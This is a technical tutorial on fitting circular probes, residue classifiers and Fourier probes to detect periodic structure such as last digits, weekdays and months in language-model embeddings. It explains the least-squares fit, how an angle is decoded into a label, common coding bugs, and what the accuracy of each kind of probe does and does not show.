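# Circular and linear probes for periodic structure in model embeddings: how to fit them and what their accuracy shows

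## Periodic structure in embeddings and what a probe is

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with these vectors. The vectors for numbers, weekdays and months often have periodic structure, meaning that some feature of them repeats at regular intervals. For example, the vectors for 3, 13 and 23 are similar in some respect, and those for the seven weekdays lie roughly on a ring in a well-chosen two-dimensional view, with Sunday beside Monday. Researchers test for such structure with probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen property from another model's vectors. A circular probe is a linear map with two outputs, trained to predict the correct point on a circle. A residue classifier predicts the remainder when a number is divided by, say, 10, without requiring the remainders to form a circle. Both take little compute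 to run, but a good score is easy to overinterpret.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, whereas Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits. Levy and Geva (2024) chose these two models for that contrast in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, have single tokens for integers up to 361 and 557 respectively.

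For each token in the vocabulary the model stores one vector, the token's embedding. The embedding of "375", which we can write e(375), is the same in every sentence, because it comes straight out of a table before any layer has processed it. The layers then add to it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The vector at a position after layer l is

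h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output,

and this running sum is the hidden state at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, unroll the sum back to the start: a hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers have written at that position so far. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the hidden state at "Monday" can therefore carry traces of the word "Two". The embedding of "Monday" cannot.

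A probe on embeddings tests what the model stores about a token in general, while a probe on hidden states tests what the model represents at one point in one computation. A number that the tokeniser splits into several tokens has no embedding of its own, so Levy and Geva used the hidden state at its last token instead. They left the earliest layers out of their averages because a model needs a few layers to combine the tokens.

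### Periods, circles and harmonics

As whole numbers increase from 0, the last digit runs from 0 to 9 and then starts again. Its period T, the number of steps after which the pattern repeats, is 10. Even and odd numbers alternate, so that pattern has period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that both patterns are natural for a model to track, because we write numbers in base 10 and knowing whether a number is even is useful in many tasks.

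The integers that leave the same remainder when divided by T, written n mod T, form a residue class. For T = 10, the integers from 0 to 999 fall into ten classes of a hundred members each, and one of these classes is 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 997.

Weekdays work the same way with T = 7, numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. Four days after Friday is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the day is Tuesday. The class of numbers ending in 7 contains a hundred different tokens, while the class "Monday" contains, in effect, one word, and this difference matters a lot in practice.

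A circle is the obvious shape for such labels. The map that almost all of the work on this subject uses sends a label t with period T to the point

circle(t) = (cos 2πt/T, sin 2πt/T)

on the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around the origin. With T = 10 each step is a turn of 36 degrees. The label 0 goes to (1, 0), 5 goes to the opposite point (−1, 0), and 3 goes to 108 degrees, or about (−0.31, 0.95). Ten steps make a full turn, so 13 lands exactly where 3 does. On the number line 9 and 0 are nine units apart, but on the circle they are neighbours, as close as 4 and 5. Adding also becomes simple: to add k, rotate by k steps, and the wrapping round takes care of itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with angles, where 370 degrees and 10 degrees have the same cosine.

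Both coordinates are necessary, because the cosine alone gives 3 and 7 the same value and only the sine separates them. Period 2 is a degenerate case. The sine is zero for every integer, so the "circle" reduces to two points on a line, and a single direction separates even from odd numbers.

A point can also go round faster. Replace t by kt in the formula, for a whole number k, and the point makes k turns in every T steps. Waves of this kind, whose frequency is a whole multiple of 1/T, are the harmonics of the period, and each of them still repeats every T steps. In algebra the same maps go by the name of characters, the term that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) uses. For the last digit they look like this:

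| k | Steps per turn | Where the ten digits land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ten points, in the order 0, 1, 2, … 9 |
| 2 | 5 | five points, with 0 and 5 together, 1 and 6 together, and so on |
| 3 | 3⅓ | ten points, in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | five points, paired as for k = 2 but in a different order |
| 5 | 2 | two points, even and odd |

From k = 6 to k = 9, the same arrangements repeat, but the digits run around the circle in the opposite direction. In the third row, all ten digits have their own place on the circle, yet the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 3. A circular probe whose target is the plain order 0 to 9 tests only for the arrangement in the first row.

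To see which of these waves a set of embeddings contains, researchers use a Fourier transform along the token index. Take one coordinate of the embedding and write down its value for 0, then for 1, then for 2, up to the last single-token number, as if these were readings from an instrument at successive moments. The transform measures how strongly that sequence rises and falls in step with a wave of a given frequency. Do this for every coordinate and add up the squared strengths, and the result is the power at that frequency. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write it for N numbers as

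F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), with n running from 0 to N − 1,

where the power at frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν). A Fourier spike at period T is a visible peak in the power at ν = 1/T compared with the frequencies around it.

The transform samples only the frequencies 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, so it helps to choose an N divisible by T. Kantamneni and Tegmark had the numbers 0 to 361 available in GPT-J but effectively used only the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, because 360 has many divisors. A spike in the spectrum also doesn't determine the shape of the wave. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for multiples of 10 and 0 for all other numbers. This coordinate flags round numbers and contains no circle, but its spectrum has equal peaks at all the harmonics of 10.

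### Why probes train on frozen vectors

To probe a trained model, a researcher runs it on a set of inputs, saves the vectors from some layer, and trains a separate model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from those vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this general scheme and traces the practice to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

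Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers. Training a probe must not alter the model, just as a thermometer should not heat the water, so their set-up kept the probe's error signal from flowing back into the model. Otherwise the vectors would shift to suit the label, and a high score would show only that the model can learn the property, which is rarely in doubt. When the vectors are frozen, any information the probe finds was already in them. Freezing them also makes fitting a linear classifier a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

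Probes are restricted to linear maps to test whether a simple map can extract the information, not just whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio observe that a layer cannot add information about the input, yet a simple classifier often does better on later layers than on earlier ones. This happens because later layers can make the information easier to extract. If every number token has its own distinct vector, a lookup table can recover the token from the vector, and with it the last digit, the number of prime factors or anything else about the number. Saying that the embedding contains the last digit is then true but uninformative.

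Asking whether a probe can recover a property from an embedding is informative only if the probe is of a stated, simple kind and is tested on examples outside its training set. In the following sections, a property is decodable if a probe recovers it under these conditions. For example, a linear probe that was trained on 3, 13 and 23 and then correctly predicts the last digit of 583 has used something that the embeddings of these numbers share.

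### From modular addition to weekdays

Interest in circles began with networks far smaller than any language model. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 53, where sums wrap round to 0 at 53, and plotted the learned embeddings on their first two principal components, the two directions along which the vectors vary most. The plot showed no structure early in training, but when the network reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, the 53 numbers lay on a circle. They noted that no method of reducing dimensions is sure to reveal a structure that exists.

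Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer uses circles in its embeddings to add modulo 113. The embeddings turn each number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. Later parts of the network combine these with the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, so adding a number amounts to a rotation, and the output is highest for the number whose angle matches the result. Their first piece of evidence was a Fourier transform of the embedding table. Six frequencies stood out in the embeddings, but only five appeared to matter in the later parts of the network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this method the "Clock" algorithm and described other networks that solve the same task differently, some with embeddings that form no circle.

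A circle is perhaps unsurprising in those networks, since their task wraps around. Neither ordinary text nor ordinary addition requires numbers to wrap, but Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found periodic structure in models trained on text. They applied the Fourier transform to each column of GPT-2-XL's table of number embeddings and saw peaks at periods 2, 2.5 (the fourth harmonic of 10), 5 and 10. Other pretrained models showed similar patterns.

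The name "circular probe" comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* argues against the view that a model stores each concept along a single direction. Their main examples of concepts that seem to need a plane are weekdays and months. Their probe maps hidden states to the unit circle, with period T = 7 for weekdays and T = 12 for months. Levy and Geva soon applied the same probe to the individual digits of numbers, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) treats it as a natural baseline alongside linear and nonlinear probes.

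### Four separate claims

Researchers readily conclude from a plot, a spectrum or an accuracy figure that a model "represents numbers on a circle". That phrase can express at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The spectrum has a spike. Along the number line, the embeddings have more power at period T than at nearby periods. Checking this takes no labels and no training, only the table of embeddings and a Fourier transform.
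2. The residue class is decodable. A probe of a stated kind, shown the vector of a number it was not trained on, predicts n mod T better than chance. A spike does not guarantee this, because differences among the members of a class can drown the differences between classes.
3. The classes are arranged in a circle. In some plane the average vectors of the classes lie around a ring in the right order, with 9 next to 0. Ten classes that pointed in ten unrelated directions would be perfectly decodable and would have no such order.
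4. The model uses the circle. If a researcher moves a hidden state from one place on the circle to another and lets the run continue, the output changes to match. For "Two days from Monday is", moving Monday's point to Thursday's should turn the answer from Wednesday into Saturday.

People usually care about the last of these, and the other three together do not establish it. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector can hold information that no later computation uses, including information left over from earlier processing. A probe detects this leftover information as easily as information the model uses.

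Not all four claims make sense for every kind of label. With seven weekday embeddings, a Fourier transform can sample only the frequencies 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7. These are all harmonics of the seven-day cycle, so there are no other frequencies for a spike to stand out from. For weekdays and months, the evidence has to come from probes, the geometry of the vectors and interventions.

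## How to fit a circular probe and read an angle from it

Fitting a circular probe takes a single matrix equation. Most of the choices, and most of the mistakes, come before it, in preparing the vectors, or after it, in turning two numbers back into one label. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect one vector per example, together with its label t.
2. Subtract the mean vector.
3. Optionally, keep only the vectors' top few principal components.
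4. Regress the result onto circle(t) by least squares.
5. Compute the angle of the two outputs with the function atan2.
6. Divide the angle by the step between labels, round to the nearest whole number, and turn T back into 0.

### Preparing the vectors

Each vector comes from one layer and one token position, and the label has to be something a vector at that position could encode. Levy and Geva gave the model only a number and used one of its digits as the label. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar and clock questions. They trained probes at the final token, the equals sign, of prompts such as "8+5=", and their label was the sum, 13, which does not appear in the prompt. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* also takes its vectors from the equals sign, and compares two labels there: the hundreds digit of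 the correct sum and the hundreds digit of the model's own answer. All of these studies train a separate probe for each layer.

The M training vectors form the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and their target points circle(t) form the rows of a matrix Y with two columns. Subtracting the column means x̄ and ȳ from X and Y gives the centred matrices Xc and Yc. If every label occurs equally often, ȳ is zero, because T evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre. The mean x̄ is usually not zero, and a linear map without a constant term can't remove it. Test vectors must have the training mean x̄ subtracted, not their own mean.

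Step 3 uses principal component analysis (PCA) to replace each vector's d coordinates with its coordinates along the k directions of greatest variation. The remaining steps are the same, with k in place of d.

### The least-squares solution

The probe is the d × 2 matrix W that minimises the summed squared distance between outputs and targets, ‖XcW − Yc‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (XcᵀXc)⁻¹ XcᵀYc,

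and for a new vector x the two outputs are

(c, s) = ȳ + Wᵀ(x − x̄).

Multiplying this out gives a linear map with intercept ȳ − Wᵀx̄, so centring the data is equivalent to fitting an intercept.

The inverse exists only if the centred vectors span all d dimensions, which takes more than d examples. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and many probing datasets are smaller than that. Infinitely many maps then fit the training data equally well. One remedy is to replace the inverse by the pseudoinverse, W = Xc⁺Yc, which picks the map with the smallest weights. The other is a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖W‖² to the quantity being minimised and changes the solution to

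W = (XcᵀXc + λI)⁻¹ XcᵀYc.

This inverse exists for every λ above zero. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, computing the same W as Xcᵀ(XcXcᵀ + λI)⁻¹Yc takes less computation, because the matrix to invert is only M × M. As λ goes to zero, both forms approach the pseudoinverse solution.

Ridge and PCA both reduce the weight on directions in which the training data vary little. Ridge does this gradually, multiplying the least-squares weight along each principal direction by q/(q + λ), where q is the sum of the squared training coordinates in that direction. Directions with a lot of variation keep nearly all their weight, and directions with little variation lose most of it. PCA does this abruptly, keeping the full weight on the top k directions and none on the others.

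### From two outputs to a label

The angle of the output is θ = atan2(s, c), with the sine first. Unlike a plain arctangent of s/c, atan2 uses the signs of both arguments and so distinguishes opposite points on the circle. It returns values between −180° and 180°, so add 360° to the negative ones. The label is then

t = round(θ · T / 360°) mod T.

In base 10, the digit 7 sits at 7 × 36 = 252°, which is the point (−0.309, −0.951). The table shows this target and two possible probe outputs. The last column gives the smallest shift of the output, in any direction, that would change the digit read from it.

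| Output (c, s) | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Digit read | Radius | Smallest shift that changes the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.309, −0.951) | 252° | 7.00 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| (−0.25, −0.80) | 252.6° | 7.02 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| (−0.05, −0.10) | 243.4° | 6.76 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.018 |

Both outputs count as correct, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the second would have been read as 6 if it had shifted by 0.018, about a fourteenth of the shift needed to change the reading of the first.

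### What the radius says

The radius of an output is r = √(c² + s²). The regression targets have radius 1, but the outputs usually have a smaller radius. For a least-squares fit without a penalty and with balanced labels, the average of r times the cosine of the angular error over the training examples exactly equals R², the share of the targets' variance that the fit accounts for. The outputs of a probe with an R² of 0.7 therefore lie, on average, 0.7 of the way from the centre towards the correct point. This makes the probe's own typical radius a better reference than 1 for judging the radius of an output.

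An output near the centre can also come from mixed evidence. Suppose some vectors are too alike for the probe to separate, and half are labelled 2 and half 7. These labels are at opposite points on the circle, so the output with the smallest squared error is the centre, where the angle is meaningless. Mixed evidence can also give a misleading angle with a large radius. If the labels are 6 and 8 instead, the best output is the midpoint between their points, which has a radius of 0.81 and an angle of 252°. This looks like a fairly confident 7, although none of the examples is a 7.

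The radius sometimes carries information too. Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2's weekday and month circles, the direction of greatest variation was a kind of "intensity", which showed up as distance from the centre. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. They also moved the weekday point in Mistral 7B to a grid of different radii and angles, recorded the model's answers, and concluded from the pattern that the angle encodes the weekday. This experiment is the best argument for reading only the angle, but it doesn't show that the radius should be discarded, and the distribution of radii is easy to report alongside the accuracy.

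Some probes discard the radius. Fu and colleagues project each number's embedding to two dimensions and then divide by the radius, so every point lands exactly on the unit circle. The two outputs in the table above become (−0.298, −0.954) and (−0.447, −0.894), which look about equally good. The probe reads 84% of the held-out numbers correctly in one model and 11%, about chance, in another. In the plots, however, the thousand number tokens of each model all lie on the circle, and only the colours of the points show the difference.

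### How large an error the angle can absorb

T evenly spaced labels on a circle are 360°/T apart, and the boundary between neighbours is halfway, so a reading is correct if the angle is off by less than 180°/T. This tolerance is 25.7° for the seven weekdays, 18° for the ten digits and 15° for the twelve months. For a circle with a position for every number from 0 to 999, it is 0.18°. At radius 1, that is a sideways shift of about 0.003, compared with 0.31 for the digits.

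Noise limits how many values a probe can distinguish on one circle, even though a thousand points can fit there in principle. If a probe's outputs lie at radius 1 with random errors of standard deviation 0.1 on each axis, the angle is typically off by 5.7°. With this noise, the probe gives the right label about 99.8% of the time on a circle of ten digits, but only about 2.5% of the time on a circle of a thousand numbers. Three separate digit circles with the same noise recover all three digits of a number about 99.5% of the time if their errors are independent, because each circle has to separate only ten positions.

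Levy and Geva ran the experiment with a single circle of 2,000 positions, where the predicted angle must be within 0.09° of the correct one, and recovered the number in fewer than 1% of cases. The circle may still be present, because an error of a few degrees can put the probe's answer dozens of numbers off.

The same R² gives less accurate labels at longer periods, because the labels are closer together on the circle. If a probe reaches an R² of 0.99 and the remaining error is spread evenly over both outputs, the angle is typically off by about 4°. At period 10, an error of that size doesn't change the label. At period 100, any error above 1.8° gives the wrong label, so the probe gets only about a third of them exactly right. At period 1,000, it typically misses by about eleven labels.

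### The published variants

Papers that use the name "circular probe", or fit something very similar, differ in almost every step of the procedure.

| Source | Input | Intercept in the formula | Training | What they read off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Geva | full hidden state | none | least squares onto the circle | angle, scaled to a digit |
| Engels and colleagues | top five principal components | none | least squares onto the circle | the plane itself, for interventions |
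| Fu and colleagues | full embedding | none | linear map to two dimensions, scaled to radius 1 | anchor direction with the highest cosine similarity |
| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* | full hidden state | none | loss on the scaled angle | angle, scaled to a digit |
| Feucht and colleagues | full hidden state | one per output | separate squared-error fits for sine and cosine | R² at each period; angle and radius for interventions |

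A circular probe can be fitted to the full hidden state or to its top few principal components. Engels and colleagues had 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts, and reduced the hidden states to five components to avoid overfitting. At many layers this preserved the circle, which lay in the two directions of greatest variation. The reduction is riskier for numbers. When Levy and Geva plotted the states for 0 to 999 on their top two components in an early layer of Llama 3, they saw two half-circles along which the numbers increased, one containing the numbers below 100. A ring of tens digits appeared in a slightly later layer, but only after they averaged all the numbers that share a tens digit. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variation, which may not be the ones the label depends on, so a five-component probe can miss a circle that a probe on the full vector would find.

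For addition, where operands from 1 to 199 allow 39,601 different prompts, Feucht and colleagues fitted the probe to the full hidden state. For weekdays, months and hours, they used five components, a method they describe as particularly effective for small datasets. Choosing by dataset size seems the right rule of thumb, provided you also check whether the result holds with more components.

Engels and colleagues also reduced the hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. By clustering these directions, they found a plane in which the weekdays formed a ring, and they fitted the circular probe inside that plane. This is a much more demanding test than a fit with thousands of free weights, because a linear probe with only two input coordinates can rotate, stretch or skew the points but can't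 assemble a ring out of unrelated directions.

Four of the five formulas leave out the intercept. This makes no difference if the vectors are centred and the labels balanced, because the best intercept is then zero. It often does little harm on an uncentred full hidden state either, because among thousands of coordinates there tends to be a direction in which all the vectors have nearly the same value, and a weight on that direction acts as an intercept. Reducing the vectors to five components removes that direction, because PCA on centred data selects the directions that vary most. An intercept adds only two parameters, and there is no good reason to omit it.

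Separate sine and cosine probes have the same best solution as a joint circular probe with an intercept, because the squared distance to a point on the circle is the sum of the squared sine and cosine errors, and the two parts share no weights. Feucht and colleagues trained their separate probes step by step, for 500 passes with the optimiser Adam, so their weights may differ a little from the closed-form solution. They did this to scan all periods from 1 to 150 and see where R² was high. Separate fits also show whether one wave is much weaker than the other. At period 2, only the cosine fit is meaningful because the sine is always zero.

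The two weight vectors need not be perpendicular, but in practice they often nearly are. Feucht and colleagues singled out six periods, and at the layer they examined most closely, only period 20 was a clear exception, with a cosine similarity of −0.21 between its sine and cosine directions.

**Training on the point or on the angle.** Least-squares training penalizes a vector with the correct angle but the wrong radius. If the radius varies for reasons unrelated to the label, as in the cone that Engels and colleagues describe, training adjusts the probe partly to reduce that variation. The probe in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* avoids this by computing the angle first, multiplying it by 10/(2π) to get a number between 0 and 10, and comparing that number with the digit. Its loss is smooth ℓ1, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

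This loss has no closed-form solution, and when the output is near the centre, small changes in it can change the angle a lot. Worse, the loss does not wrap round at 360°. If the true digit is 0 and the output points to 359°, the prediction is 9.97, and the loss treats an error of one degree as an error of nearly ten digits. Training then pushes the point back through 9, 8 and 7, the long way round the circle. This problem hardly arises in the paper's main experiment, because the hundreds digits run only from 2 to 9 and the region around 0° stays empty. For labels that fill the whole circle, a loss of 1 − cos(θ − θ′), where θ′ is the angle of the true label, also ignores the radius and correctly treats 359° and 0° as one degree apart.

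Fu and colleagues compare the probe's output (c, s) with T fixed directions at the angles 360°·k/T and choose the one with the highest cosine similarity. The cosine of an angular gap is largest where the gap is smallest, so this always gives the same label as atan2 followed by correct rounding and wrapping, and it is easier to code correctly. The label is the k that maximises c·cos(2πk/T) + s·sin(2πk/T). Dividing by the radius is unnecessary because it would scale all T similarities equally, and skipping it leaves the radius available for inspection.

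### Common coding errors

Decoding fails near 360° if the rounded label does not wrap from T to 0. With ten labels, any angle above 342° rounds to 10, which is not a digit. If the errors are symmetric, about half of all true zeros fall on that side, so an otherwise accurate probe loses about 5 percentage points of accuracy, all on the digit 0. Negative angles cause a related bug, because −3 modulo 10 is 7 in Python but −3 in C and in PyTorch's fmod function.

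The scaled angle must be rounded to the nearest integer. Integer conversion usually truncates instead, so 6.97 becomes 6 rather than 7. Every output slightly below its target is then assigned the previous label, and accuracy on a good probe drops to about half. Levy and Geva's written formula stops at the scaled angle, so anyone who copies it has to add the rounding.

**Sine and cosine swapped.** In most libraries, atan2 takes the sine first, while the usual definition of circle(t) lists the cosine first. Levy and Geva's notation also passes the cosine to atan2 first, so translating it literally into code would swap the two. The swap turns θ into 90° − θ. For digits, 90° is two and a half steps, so every prediction lands halfway between two labels. Only 1 and 6 can still be read correctly, each about half the time, which makes the overall accuracy 10%. For weekdays, only Tuesday is read correctly,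 so the accuracy is one in seven. Both figures equal chance, so the bug looks like the absence of a circle. For months the accuracy is 0%, which is below chance and so reveals the bug.

A circular probe fitted without an intercept can misread uncentred data, even when the structure is perfectly circular. Suppose the vectors have just two coordinates and the ten digits lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the point (3, 0). With an intercept, the fit is exact. Without one, least squares gives the first coordinate a weight of only 0.053, because a larger weight would also magnify the constant 3. The cosine output then stays between 0.11 and 0.21 for all ten digits, so the probe never reads an angle in the left half of the circle. It reads the digits 1 to 4 as 2, the digits 6 to 9 as 8, and both 0 and 5 as 0, which gives an accuracy of 30%.

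A short test on artificial data catches all four errors. The first part places the T labels on a circle, rotates each point back by 5°, and passes the points straight to the readout, which should return every label unchanged. Label 0 now sits at 355°, so it comes back wrong if the readout doesn't wrap around. Truncating instead of rounding returns the previous label, and swapping the two coordinates scrambles the order. The second part adds a large constant vector to the unrotated points and runs the complete fit, which should still recover every label.

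## Which probe answers which question

A circular probe tests only for labels arranged in their natural order around a ring, so it can fail on information that another simple probe decodes perfectly.

### Two dimensions or T − 1

A residue classifier computes a score w_r·x + b_r for each of the T classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Only the differences between scores matter, so subtracting w_0 from every weight vector changes no prediction and leaves at most T − 1 nonzero vectors. The classifier can therefore use up to T − 1 directions. The T class means also span at most T − 1 directions around their common centre.

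A circular probe uses only two directions in the embedding space. Its score for label k is c·cos(2πk/T) + s·sin(2πk/T), where c and s are the probe's two outputs. This score is linear in the embedding, like a residue classifier's. A circular probe is therefore a constrained residue classifier, and wherever it predicts the labels correctly, some residue classifier does too.

The converse does not hold, because a circular probe targets only the k = 1 wave. Any arrangement of ten class means is a sum of waves, in which harmonics k = 1 to 4 contribute up to two dimensions each and k = 5 contributes one, for a total of up to nine.

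If a residue classifier succeeds on held-out examples, a linear map can separate the classes, but they may be arranged in any way. If a circular probe succeeds, a linear map can place the classes around a ring in the assumed order. The model itself may not arrange them in a ring, because a linear map can also make a ring out of classes that point in unrelated directions. If a circular probe fails, the classes may still be separable.

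Both outcomes occur in practice. In the model where Fu and colleagues' circular probe predicted 84% of last digits correctly, a residue classifier was nearly perfect on the same embeddings. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* compared the two probes on the hundreds digit of a sum, and both reached about 92% in the last layers. When the sums were steps in a worked solution to a word problem, the residue classifier stayed at about 92% and the circular probe levelled off at about 85%. That gap is about ten of the 137 test steps, so it is weak evidence that some of the information lies outside the plane.

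### Parity and a pentagon

Suppose a model stores each number n as three coordinates:

e(n) = ((−1)ⁿ, cos 2πn/5, sin 2πn/5).

The first coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The other two place n on a pentagon according to its remainder after division by 5. Parity and this remainder together determine the last digit, so the ten classes land on ten different points, the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits lie around one pentagon in the order 0, 6, 2, 8, 4, and the odd digits 5, 1, 7, 3, 9 lie directly below them.

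A residue classifier for T = 10 classifies every digit correctly here. It can use each corner as the weight vector for its own digit, with no constant terms. The correct digit then scores 2, and the closest competitor, a neighbour on the same pentagon, scores 1.31.

A circular probe for T = 10 fails on embeddings that contain only parity and the pentagon. Its targets, the cosine and sine of 2πn/10, are the k = 1 wave, while parity is the k = 5 wave and the pentagon is the k = 2 wave. Over a full set of ten digits, waves of different harmonics are orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero. Every entry of XcᵀYc is such a sum, so the least-squares weights are all zero and R² is 0. The probe therefore outputs the centre of the circle for every number. If the code converts that point to an angle of zero, every number is decoded as 0, and with balanced digits the accuracy is 10%, which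 is chance.

Changing the loss function would not make the probe fit. The even digits come in the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 on the target circle, but they form a pentagon in the order 0, 6, 2, 8, 4 in the embeddings. A linear map can stretch, skew or flatten the pentagon, but it can't reorder the corners except by reversing them. Circular probes with T = 5 and T = 2 would both fit perfectly.

Real models seem to split the last digit this way, at least in part. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in different number bases. In base 10, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became decodable, and in base 15 those for 3, 5 and 15 did. Base 16, which can't be split into smaller coprime factors, produced none. Feucht and colleagues found separate neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track parity, the remainder after division by 5 and the last digit. That model therefore also has a period-10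 wave, which a circular probe can find. If such a probe fails on another model, that model may still have a periodic code at the divisors of T, so those are worth testing too.

### Two or three labels

Two labels always lie on a line, so a circular probe with two labels is an ordinary two-class linear probe. Levy and Geva included base 2 in their comparison of number bases, but their base-2 probes tested whether single directions encode the binary digits. The base-2 scores are therefore not evidence for or against circles.

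Three labels aren't much better for testing whether the structure is circular. A linear map with an intercept can turn any three points that don't lie on one line into an equilateral triangle, whose corners are evenly spaced on a circle. The order of the labels can't be tested either, because the only two ways of arranging three labels around a ring are mirror images. For T = 3, the residue classifier can use only T − 1 = 2 directions, and the circular probe can use both. From T = 4 upwards, the residue classifier can use directions that the circular probe can't.

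### Regression on the value

Linear regression on the value trains a single output to equal the number. It succeeds if the vectors shift steadily in one direction as the numbers grow. It can track size well and still miss the exact number. The integers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of 289, so an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 29.

This regression is unsuitable for digits because it treats 9 and 0 as far apart. If the ten digits lie on a perfect circle without noise, a least-squares fit to their values has a respectable R² of 0.63, but it predicts 3.5 for 0, 1.9 for 1 and 5.5 for 9. After rounding, eight of the ten predictions are wrong, and the other two, for 4 and 5, fall exactly on a rounding boundary.

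In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, linear regression had low accuracy at every layer, including those where the other probes reached 92%. Even if the digits were arranged in a perfect circle, it would correctly predict only four of the eight values that the hundreds digit takes in that dataset. Its low accuracy shows only that the digit's value does not lie along a line.

### Many periods at once

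If you don't know the period, you can scan a range of periods with Fourier probes. For the sums in addition problems, Feucht and colleagues found clear peaks in R² at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods, R² was still high but spread over many neighbouring periods. They still singled out 50 and 100, partly because these fit a base-10 number system.

Some of this blurring is unavoidable because the sums ran only from 2 to 398. Over that range, waves of periods 10 and 11 drift apart by 3.6 turns, so a probe can easily distinguish them. Waves of periods 100 and 110 drift apart by only about a third of a turn, so if the model has one of them, probes for both will score well. A high R² at a long period is therefore evidence for a slow wave, but not for that exact period.

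A probe can also combine many waves to identify the number itself. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier with a class for every number has no training example for a held-out number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, avoided this problem with a fixed table of sines and cosines at many frequencies for every integer from 0 to 999. Their probe learns to project the embedding and the table's rows into a shared 100-dimensional space, then picks the row that matches best. It was almost perfect on held-out numbers in nearly all the models they tried, and scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

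The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern. This model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it clearly distinguishes the numbers. The probe's failure therefore means that the embeddings encode numbers in a different shape.

### Learning the shape instead of assuming it

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which learns its targets instead of using fixed ones. It finds which functions of the label a linear map can predict, then uses them to reconstruct the curve or surface on which the model represents the labels.

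**Stage one** looks for a function f of the label z and a linear map of the vector x that agree as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f),

where J(f) is the integral of the squared second derivative, a penalty on wiggly functions. Setting everything to zero would be a perfect but useless solution, so f must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training examples. Once the best function is known, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Each f is a weighted sum of simple basis functions chosen beforehand, which turns the whole stage into an eigenvalue problem with a closed-form solution. The R² of each function on held-out examples measures how well a linear map recovers it.

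**Stage two** takes these functions as given and regresses the vectors on them, which yields a direction u_k for each function f_k. This direction usually differs from w_k. The weights w_k are the best way to read the function out of a vector full of other content, whereas u_k is the direction in which the average vector moves as the function changes. The estimated shape is the curve

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

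Modell tried the method on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most predictable function was very close to the release year, so its R² almost matched that of regression on the year. But regression on the year alone would not have shown that a linear map could also predict several other functions, or that a suitable rotation of the top five separated the decades.

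Modell suggests modular arithmetic as a future application. For last digits, the natural choice is to let f take a free value for each of the ten labels. If the digits form only a single ring, the cosine and sine of the label, up to a rotation, will have a high R², and the remaining functions will have an R² near zero. For the prism, three functions will have an R² of 1, and none will contain a period-10 wave. Ten unrelated directions would give nine equally good functions, so no ring would stand out, although a circular probe would succeed on them. Comparing the lengths of the u_k also helps, because a function can be highly predictable even if it moves the vectors very little.

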